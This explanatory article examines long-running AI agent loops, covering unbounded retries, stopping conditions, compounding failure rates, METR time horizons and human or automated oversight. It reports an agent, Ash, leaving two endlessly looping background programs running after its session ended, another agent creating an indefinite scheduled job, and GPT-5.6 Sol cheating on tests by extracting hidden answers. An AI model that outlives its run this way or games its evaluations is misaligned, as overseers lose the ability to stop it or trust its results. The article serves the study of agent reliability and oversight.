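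The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a retry without a limit. NVIDIA's sample code for a customer-service assistant contains a similar loop. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." and calls the model again, repeating until the answer is not empty. Another 16 cases were tool loops like the one in bisheng, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns.

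The 47 projects are 0.7% of those examined, which suggests that most developers either set a bound or inherit one from the framework. The true share is probably higher, because Hou and colleagues confirmed seven loops the analyser had missed when they searched with two other AI-based methods, and they searched only the 264 projects that already had a candidate. The filtering results also varied somewhat between runs, with two repetitions at the same settings recovering 64 and 60 of the 68 loops. The researchers confirmed the faults by reading code, so the figures don't show how often these programs have failed to stop in practice.

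### Loops that end but get nowhere

IAL-Scan can't detect an agent that has a proper limit but makes no progress. Hou and colleagues exclude this case because the code doesn't reveal it. For example, an agent with a limit of 50 steps can search for the landlord's phone number 50 times in slightly different words. The limit stops the agent as intended, but by then it has read 1.275 million tokens without finding the number.

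Useful agents often repeat steps, so repetition alone is not a reliable sign that a run should end. A heartbeat lists the unread mail every half hour, and a programming agent runs the same tests after each correction. How an agent interprets its results may be a better guide. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared successful and failed runs of agents that make diagnoses, and found that verification failures, such as accepting a wrong result as correct, strongly predicted task failure.

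The harness can also measure the environment instead of the agent's actions. For the inbox agent, it could count the unsorted emails after each step and end the run if the number hasn't fallen for ten steps. That works because the task has a quantity that should go down. Research and negotiation rarely have one, and an agent that reads for twenty steps before it writes anything would look stuck by such a measure. A person or a second model then has to judge whether the run is making progress, and if a model does it, the decision to stop again depends on a model's output.

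### Stopping an agent and stopping what it started

*Agents of Chaos* describes two attempts to trap Ash in a loop, in which similar requests had opposite results. In the first, someone other than Ash's owner asked it to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, its own heartbeat checklist, which a scheduled job had updated. It checked again at growing intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable, and stopped. The request included a stopping condition, and Ash applied it sensibly.

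The second request was meant to trap Ash in a loop. Ash had to record the time of its latest check in the heartbeat checklist and watch the same file for signs that it was out of date, so each check would change the file being checked. Ash wrote two small programs, one to update the file and one to monitor it, started both in the background and announced "Setup Complete!" Ash itself did not loop, but both programs did, with no condition for ending. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly identified the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down later. It still left the two programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

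By the measures described so far, this run was a success. The model stopped requesting tools, the harness ended the run, and the run stayed well within its limits. But two programs continued the work. They made no model calls, so a step limit or token budget could not have stopped them. Stopping the agent would not have stopped them either, because its part had already finished.

Anything that outlasts a run has to be stopped separately, including scheduled jobs, helper agents and subscriptions to paid services. During the nine-day conversation between the agents Ash and Flux, Flux set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. Anyone who ended the conversation would also have had to find and delete that job. Restarting the machine ends a background program but may not remove a scheduled job, because the scheduler keeps its list of jobs on disk.

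The harness can limit the damage by recording every process that a run starts. It can then end those processes with the run, or give each one an expiry date that somebody has to renew. Neither measure would recall an email or cancel an order with a shop, so controls on actions like these have to apply before the agent takes them.

Ash's announcement also shows why a clean finish is weak evidence of success. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without a clear error. A harness that records only whether a run ended would count these runs as successes.

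### Stopping too early

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified the failures in 1,642 records from seven multi-agent frameworks. Unnecessary repetition of steps made up 15.7% of the failures, and not recognising when to stop made up 12.4%. Stopping before the task was complete made up only 6.2% overall, but it was common in AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated everyday apps.

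These systems used older models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. They also measure how common each kind of failure was, not how much harm it did. An agent that runs too long runs up a visible bill, but one that stops too early may confidently summarize half the work, and nobody notices the rest is missing until they need it. Groups of agents can stop early by agreeing too soon, which *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists as premature consensus. If the harness ends a discussion once all the agents agree, the discussion can end because one agent gave a wrong answer and the others copied it.

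A limit can also stop a run before the task is finished. Suppose a task needs 60 steps and the limit is 50. The agent reads 1.275 million tokens and fails. A developer who tries again with the same limit pays for those tokens twice, while ten more steps would have finished the task using another 555,000. Hou and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave OpenAI's Codex three minutes per project to search for infinite loops. It found 50 of the 68 loops, but reached the time limit or an error limit in 75 of the 264 projects. They don't report how many of the 18 missed loops it would have found with more time.

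People also stop agents by mistake. Before the deliberate attempts in *Agents of Chaos*, an owner saw two agents answering each other without pause, panicked, and shut Flux down. A person had been prompting the agents every few messages, so the exchange would have ended when that person lost interest.

When a run stops can matter as much as how long it lasts. If the woman's agent emails the plumber to confirm Thursday at step 50 and reaches its limit before it can add the visit to the calendar, the plumber will arrive when nobody expects him. A harness can avoid this by treating the two actions as a unit, or by warning the model a few steps before the limit so that it can finish what it has begun and write down what remains.

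## How far a long run can be predicted

Predicting whether a long run will succeed, what steps it will take and what limits it will stay within requires separate evidence for each. Suppose a woman asks her agent to find somebody to replace her boiler, and leaves it working over the weekend. She might want to know whether it will have a booking by Monday, whom it will write to, and how much it will spend on model calls. A $20 budget in the harness caps the spending but doesn't tell her whether the agent will get a booking. Success rates on similar tasks help predict that, but the agent could get a booking through many different sequences of steps. A log of last weekend's run shows one sequence in detail, but this weekend's run may differ from the second step onward.

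### How small failure rates add up

The simplest forecast treats a long run as a series of chances to fail. If each iteration fails with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in N iterations is

1 − (1 − e)^N

*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to the safeguards around an agent. A safeguard that works 95% of the time has about a 51% chance of failing at least once in 14 iterations. An agent with a 30-minute heartbeat completes 14 iterations in seven hours.

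The same arithmetic makes small improvements valuable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate the number of steps H after which the chance of a flawless run falls to s, when p is the chance of getting one step right:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate s of one half, the run length H is about 14 steps if accuracy per step is 95%, 69 steps if it is 99%, and 693 steps if it is 99.9%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show in a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete runs about ten times as long at the same success rate.

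Both calculations assume that failures in different iterations are independent, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on this. Suppose the safeguard always fails in 5% of installations and never fails in the rest. The chance of at least one failure is then 5%, however many iterations are run. If instead no installation ever has more than one failure, the chance after 14 iterations is 14 × 5%, or 70%. An average failure rate of 5% per iteration is therefore compatible with any chance of failure from 5% to 70% over 14 iterations.

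The formula also treats every failure as final, although an agent that mislabels an invoice can correct the label at the next step. If the agent makes a mistake in 5% of steps but repairs four out of five, its rate of lasting mistakes is 1%, and the run length at which it has an even chance of success rises from 14 steps to 69. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's best-known measurements, found that newer models were much better than an early GPT-4 at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating actions that had failed.

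An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. A programming agent can find mistakes by running a test and reading the error message. But Reid and colleagues point out that long-range planning has no correct answer to check a plan against, and early errors compound over every later step.

### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning to test whether the error rate stays constant. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

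To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the context with ones they had written, some deliberately wrong. Even when the history contained no mistakes, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more wrong answers the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after a correct history but still got worse after one with errors.

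Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training a model to produce likely continuations of a text, since another wrong sum is a likely continuation of a page of wrong sums. Self-conditioning starts only after a mistake, so it can't change the chance of a flawless run. It does matter for most real tasks, because an agent can usually make a few mistakes and still succeed.

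Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the history also helped models that didn't reason. Deleting failed attempts from the context might therefore improve a harness's results, but the model may then repeat them, as it can after compaction.

The researchers also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list whose values they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. These are 2025 models, and adding numbers is much simpler than a task like finding someone to fit a boiler.

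### Success as a half-life

METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple account of what happens at other lengths in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A longer task contains more steps, and each one could end the attempt. Ord assumed a constant hazard, meaning that an agent that hasn't failed yet always has the same chance of failing in the next minute's worth of work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

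S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. This is the compounding formula with human working time in place of iterations, and h plays the part of a half-life in radioactive decay. If h is 16 hours, the agent has about a 4.2% chance of failing in each hour's worth of work, and the model predicts 80% success on tasks of about 5.2 hours.

Measured success rates fell faster than a constant hazard predicts. A constant hazard would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found it to be between a sixth and a quarter. For a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that would give an 80% horizon of about 2.7 to 4 hours.

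In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

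*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* models success without a hazard rate. It treats an attempt like a chess game between the agent and the task, where the task's length reflects its rating. In the simplest version, the agent succeeds with probability h / (h + t), where h is its 50% horizon and t is the task's length. The table compares the three formulas for a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Chance of success | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | Chess-style rating |
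|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 4 hours |
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 10% | 53 hours | 118 hours | 144 hours |

The choice of formula matters most when users need high reliability. Ord compared the Weibull curve with the type of curve METR uses, which belongs to the same family as the chess-style formula. The two curves fitted the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon was one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

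### Current time horizons

GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about four minutes in 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

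Mythos Preview is therefore a poor test of Ord's original model. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours, but the prediction rises with the 50% horizon, which has no firm upper limit. If the true 50% horizon were 40 hours, the predicted 80% horizon would be nearly 13 hours. A measured 80% horizon below 5.2 hours would be evidence against a constant hazard rate, but uncertainty in both measurements would make the size of the discrepancy hard to judge.

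The estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the model's cheating. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or uses a forbidden strategy, for example by extracting hidden code that contains the expected answer. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. An agent can reach the right answer by breaking the rules, so a success rate that ignores the rules is a poor guide to what the agent will do unattended.

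Later evaluations relied on other evidence. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access to the model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Human working time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing from people who completed them and used an expert's estimate instead. They also found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30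 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The figure doesn't mean that somebody can leave an agent alone for 16 hours. An agent that checks an inbox every half hour, 48 times, is doing 48 separate pieces of work, not one long task. METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and mostly involve software. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The boiler job involves tradespeople who may not reply and a customer who may change her mind, so a horizon measured mostly on software tasks gives only a rough idea of the agent's chances.

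### Whether the risk falls during a run

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that METR's curves can't establish that the hazard falls as a task goes on, because they compare different tasks of different lengths. If it does fall, an agent that has worked well for ten hours is less likely to fail in its eleventh hour than it was in its first, which would help a person choose when to check on it.

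Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, and its hazard stays constant within each task. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks, 27% of nine-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. Someone who treated these figures as stages of a single task would conclude that 28% of attempts fail in the first hour but only 7% of surviving attempts fail in the tenth. The hazard appears to fall only because the figures mix two kinds of task, and almost all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

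Zhao shows that repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. Under constant hazard, two runs of length t carry the same total risk as one run of length 2t:

(2^(−t/h))² = 2^(−2t/h)

If the hazard stays constant during a task, an agent should succeed twice in a row on five-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once on ten-hour tasks. This is true of each task whatever its half-life, so it is also true of the average over many tasks. The matching single task is more than twice as long if the hazard falls during a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

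In METR's newer data, the median estimate for the leading models was about 1.4 times as long, which points to a rising hazard. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. In the older data, there was evidence against a constant or falling hazard for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. In the newer data, the same comparison gave such evidence for three of five models. But this evidence disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

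The test assumes that repeated runs of a task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. METR's data can't confirm either assumption. A task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent, which would look the same as a rising hazard. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao writes that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. The paper gives strong reasons not to infer a falling hazard from the curves, but much weaker evidence that the hazard rises.

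Running the same task at several lengths would give better evidence. Sinha and colleagues did this with their running-total task and found that accuracy per turn fell over time, but they tested only that one artificial task. For now, ten hours of good work is not a sound reason to stop checking on an agent.

### Running the same task again

An agent with a 50% success rate might succeed half the time on every task, or always succeed on half the tasks and always fail on the others. METR found that GPT-5 fell between these two cases. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

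The difference affects how well one run predicts the next. The table compares this pattern, assuming the tasks with mixed results succeed half the time, with a set of tasks that all have an even chance of success.

| | Every task has an even chance | A third always work, a third never do |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| A second run succeeds after a first success | 50% | 83% |
| Ten runs all succeed | 0.1% | 33% |
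| At least one of ten runs succeeds | 99.9% | 67% |

Retrying a failed task helps less than it would if the attempts were independent, because many failed tasks are beyond the agent however often it tries. One trial run of a daily task is therefore quite informative about how later runs will go.

METR's wider data also show that repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same result. In a count Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. In another analysis Zhao cites, the single-run horizon was about 2.3 to 2.4 times the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, that task length would be about seven hours.

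These figures cover only success and failure. Two runs that both pass METR's automatic scorer may have written completely different programs.

### Where repeated calls lead

Runs that start with identical contexts can diverge because the software picks tokens at random. Suppose two runs of the boiler search have a 10% chance of choosing different actions at each step. The chance that they still match is 48% after seven steps and 12% after twenty. Diverging doesn't always matter. If one run reads the reviews before the prices and the other does the reverse, both may contact the same plumber.

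Mathematicians study such processes by applying the same rule over and over to its own result. For a loop of model calls, the rule is

a(t+1) = F(a(t))

where a(t) is the text at step t, and F inserts it into a fixed prompt and calls the model. The sequence may converge, so that later texts stay close to one another. It may cycle, like the two agents that kept swapping choices when they acted at the same time. It may also keep wandering.

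A loop can also be sensitive to small differences. Suppose the difference between two runs starts at a thousandth of its maximum size and grows by half at every step. It reaches the maximum in about 17 steps. Making the initial difference ten times smaller delays this by fewer than six steps, so knowing the starting point more precisely lets us predict only a little further ahead. If the difference instead shrinks by a fifth at every step, only about 2% of the initial difference remains after 17 steps.

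*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) compared two such loops using a small 8-billion-parameter model. Both started with a sentence about music connecting people and ran for 50 iterations. In one loop, the model had to make the sentence slightly more natural without changing its meaning. In the other, it had to summarize the sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. A separate program converted each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the sentences were, with 1 as the maximum.

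The rewriting loop settled into one region of meaning after about 20 iterations and stayed there until the end. Each sentence scored between 0.82 and 0.95 for similarity to the one before, and similarity to the original levelled off at about 0.75. In the negating loop, similarity between neighbouring sentences was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original was mostly below 0.2. Tacheny observed no cycles there, although one might expect two negations to lead back to the starting idea.

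The experiment shows that a prompt can determine whether a loop settles, even when nobody can predict the exact sentences it will produce. Tacheny's broader claim that such loops are "predictable and controllable" goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from two prompts, one small model and one starting sentence. The study also didn't compare runs that began with slightly different sentences, so it doesn't measure how sensitive a loop is to small changes in its starting sentence.

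Most agents also receive information from outside the model, which can reduce or increase the differences between runs. If two programming agents begin with different code but have to pass the same tests, the error messages push them towards programs that behave alike. An irreversible action increases the differences. If one run of the boiler search emails a plumber who is free on Monday and the other emails one who never replies, the two runs will have little in common from then on.

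It is therefore often more realistic to forecast the general kind of behaviour than the steps. When Szeider ran agents without a task, for example, the choice of model was a good guide to whether a run would produce a project or philosophy.

### When several agents share the work

How errors add up in a team depends on how the agents use one another's work. Suppose each agent does its part correctly 95% of the time. These are the chances that the final result is right under different arrangements:

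| Arrangement | Final result is right |
|---|---|
| One agent does the whole job | 95% |
| Three agents work in sequence, each relying on the one before | 86% |
| The same sequence, with a final check that finds and repairs four in five faulty results | 97% |
| Three agents do the same job and vote, with independent errors | 99% |
| Three agents vote, but all make the same error in 4% of cases | 96% |

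The comparison may slightly understate the sequence's reliability, because dividing a job can make each part easier. It also assumes that the final check never rejects good work. Even so, it shows why adding agents can raise or lower reliability, and why a vote loses most of its value when the agents make the same mistakes.

Copies of one model are likely to make many of the same errors. In METR's pattern for GPT-5, the model always solves a third of the tasks and never solves another third, so a majority vote among three copies would not change the result on either group. If the model solves the remaining tasks half the time, a majority of three is also right half the time, and the overall success rate stays at 50%. Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on their running totals and found only marginal gains.

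Agents that communicate can also pass errors to one another, as when a false belief about scoring spread on the July message board. Hundreds of agents shared the mistake, so a forecast that multiplied their individual error rates would have missed it.

### Why tests of single runs aren't enough

Suppose a developer tests the inbox check six times, the number of runs METR launches for each of its tasks, and it works every time. If the true failure rate were 39%, six successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time. To rule out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence, the developer would need 299 successes in a row.

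After 299 clean runs, an agent's failure rate could still be close to 1%. In a loop with 48 heartbeats a day, that would mean a failure about every two days. To have a 95% chance of running for 30 days without a failure, the agent would need a failure rate below about 1 in 28,000. Confirming that would take about 84,000 clean runs, or nearly five years of heartbeats.

Developers can run thousands of copies of an agent at once instead of waiting five years, but each copy starts with fresh files. In a real loop, the 300th run starts with whatever the previous 299 left behind. Developers testing the run that saved the faulty note about the landlord might have found nothing wrong, because the note did no harm until three weeks later.

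Checks that run alongside the agent can have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues found that safety checks that start afresh with every run can miss harm spread over several runs.

A better test would run the whole loop for as long as its users intend to leave it on, with memory carried over from one run to the next. A simulated clock can shorten the wait, but the developer must still pay for every model call. A 30-day trial contains up to 1,440 heartbeats but is only one observation of the loop's behavior over a month. Even 299 such trials without a failure would show only that fewer than about 1% of months are likely to go wrong, and only for the model, harness and environment tested.

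## What a person can see and stop while the agents run

Tests can't rule out rare failures in a long run, so somebody may have to notice one while the agent is working. The woman whose agent spends the weekend looking for someone to replace her boiler can limit its permissions before she leaves, approve individual actions, answer its questions, watch and interrupt it, or read the log on Monday.

### Five chances to step in

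| What she does | What she sees | How long she has | What she can no longer undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets permissions before the run | The accounts, tools and spending limits the agent will have | As long as she likes | Nothing, since the agent hasn't acted yet |
| Approves an action | One proposed action, such as an email and its recipient | As long as the harness holds the action | Earlier actions that needed no approval |
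| Answers a question | Whatever the model put in the question | Until the harness stops waiting | Anything the agent did before it asked |
| Watches and interrupts | Messages and tool requests as they appear | Often a few seconds | Emails, payments and other final actions already completed |
| Reads the log afterwards | Whatever the harness recorded | As long as she likes | Every final action of the whole run |

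Permissions, such as access to email without the right to send it, are the only control here that needs no attention during the run. But the person setting them has to foresee what could go wrong, and a rule can allow much more than it seems to. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let the company's programming agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". Python is a general programming language, so that rule also allows programs that delete files or send data elsewhere.

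An approval request comes before the action, but it only helps if the person understands what she is approving. An email to a plumber is easy to judge, but a long computer command may not be. Checking the finished work later doesn't make up for approving something she didn't understand. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code an agent produces.

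The user gets a question only if the model outputs one, and she depends on the model for the facts in it. If the model overlooks two available plumbers and outputs a question about whether to book the only one free, she won't learn about the other two. If the question arrives at two in the morning while she is asleep, the harness has to wait until she wakes up, end the run, or let the model continue without an answer.

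A person watching an agent work may still be reading an email when the agent sends it. She can read the log afterwards at her own pace, but by then she can only repair what the agent has done. If the agent booked a plumber for Monday and he turned down another job to keep the day free, cancelling won't get him that job back.

### From operator to observer

Designers can combine these controls in different ways. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user plays. For the boiler job, they would look like this:

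- As an operator, she plans the search and does most of it herself. The agent summarizes a page or suggests a search term, and acts only when she tells it to.
- As a collaborator, she shares the planning and the work with the agent. She can edit what it has written or take over any of its tasks.
- As a consultant, she gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and does the work. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take over.
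- As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action that requires her consent. She can specify some of those actions in advance.
- As an observer, she can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's ability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user at every step, or let a weak one handle a simple job alone. They think the risks of the observer level outweigh its benefits in most cases. They suggest possible exceptions, including agents in a closed environment and tasks so complex that a person's corrections would make the result worse.

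These roles describe what the design allows, which may differ from what the person does. An approver may be asleep, or may click "yes" without reading. Feng and colleagues argue, for example, that an agent that can earn money only after a simple approval carries a similar risk to one that needs no approval.

One proposal is to measure an agent's level of autonomy by running it first with nobody helping, then with a person who only approves or refuses its actions, and then with more human involvement until it succeeds often enough. This would show how much help the agent needs to finish its tasks, but not whether the person would recognise a harmful action and refuse it.

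### How much attention a hundred agents need

A person may be able to follow one agent closely, but the work grows with the number of agents. If n agents each take s steps an hour, the harness flags a fraction f of the steps for review, and each review takes m minutes, the number of people needed is

n × s × f × m / 60

In a hypothetical company, 100 agents each take 30 steps an hour, for a total of 3,000. If the harness flags 2% of those steps, people have 60 flags to review each hour. At three minutes per flag, that is 180 minutes of work, enough to fully occupy three people. To cover every hour of the week, the company would need about 13 people working 40-hour weeks.

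Three people wouldn't be enough, because flags don't arrive evenly. When several come at once, a queue forms, and three people who are always busy would have no spare time to clear it, so the backlog would tend to keep growing. By the standard formula for queues with random arrivals and varying review times, the average wait would be about a minute and a half with four people and about 20 seconds with five.

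The reviewers also need to stay alert. Suppose one step in a thousand is harmful and the harness flags every harmful step. Then 3 of the 60 flags each hour are real and 57 are false alarms. A reviewer who approves everything without reading would make the right decision 95% of the time and let every harmful action through.

Approval rates are hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But careful users might also accept 93% of requests if nearly all were harmless. To find out whether users are paying attention, someone would have to insert requests that should be refused and count how many are approved.

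A company could instead reserve human approval for actions that nobody can reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that these make up 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface for developers. At that rate, the hundred agents would take 24 irreversible actions an hour, which would take 72 minutes to review, slightly more than one person could handle. But the estimate relies on Anthropic's own model, Claude, to classify single actions, and a harness would have to identify the irreversible ones before they happen. Whether an action is reversible can also depend on facts the harness doesn't have, such as whether a deleted file has a backup.

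### How people supervise in practice

The most detailed public figures come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. Anthropic measured turns, which start when the agent begins work and end when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

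Users also changed how they supervised as they gained experience:

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the harness approves every action automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation. Anthropic thinks this suggests the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

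A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each message from a person led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. The agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Half of all turns in the earlier study ended within about 45 seconds, so most people can't be reading everything the agent writes as it works.

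Both sets of Claude Code figures come from interactive sessions, in which a person starts the work and is usually nearby. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. The figures therefore provide little evidence about agents that start on a timer while their owners are asleep.

The data from the public interface covers more kinds of agent, but shows only single actions. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. That figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise least closely on the tasks where an agent has the most chances to make a mistake.

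Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did this more often. So did those who knew of security or privacy incidents, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

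The respondents reported on their own behaviour, and the researchers didn't try to recruit a representative sample. They also discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast. The percentages are therefore rough, but the gap between checking code and checking actions is still useful to know about, because a company whose programmers review code carefully can't assume that they review commands as carefully.

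### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving actions to monitoring them. A new user who checks every request can refuse a bad action before it runs, so she has little reason to interrupt. Once she turns on automatic approval, interrupting becomes her main way to correct the agent during a turn. She could therefore interrupt more often even if she paid less attention overall.

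Other causes may contribute. Claude Code requires approval by default, and some new users may not have changed the settings yet. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions in a few months are unusually heavy users, and may have been more permissive from the start.

The Decoder read the same data more sceptically and reported that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The comparison also depends on how many actions the agent takes per turn. In the later study, each message from a novice set off about five actions, compared with twelve for an expert. If the turns of new and experienced users differed by that much, new users would interrupt 1 time per 100 actions and experienced users 0.75 times. The comparison is rough because one study measured experience by the number of sessions and the other by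 knowledge of the task. But it shows that people can interrupt more turns while interrupting a smaller share of the agent's actions.

People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action isn't a separate category among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one. The interruption rate therefore mostly measures how people steer the work and is a poor measure of how much harm they prevent.

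When a person can test and undo an agent's work, approving less and interrupting more is probably a better use of attention. A programmer can stop an agent that has taken a wrong approach and restore the previous version of the code, without having read dozens of harmless requests. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The staff could step in less without getting worse results, although the models and the product also improved over that period.

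The same habit is weaker oversight for a payment, a sent email or a leaked password, because an interruption comes too late. A harness can require approval for some actions and not others, so users can let file edits through and still check payments. Many experienced users seem to want selective checks like these. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another 2 wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. In the larger survey, Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom. In more than half of the responses, developers called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible results.

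### Automated reviewers

AI companies have also begun to replace the human approver with another model. OpenAI's Codex can act without approval inside a restricted area called a sandbox. When an action would go outside the sandbox, OpenAI's Auto-review has a separate agent read the request, consider what the user wanted and what harm the action could do, and approve or refuse it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. A person would therefore have handled 3 requests instead of 720.

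According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review changes who reviews a request but doesn't give the agent wider permissions. It can still affect how far a run goes. A request made at three in the morning used to wait for the user. Now it gets an answer immediately, so the agent may take hundreds more steps before the user wakes up.

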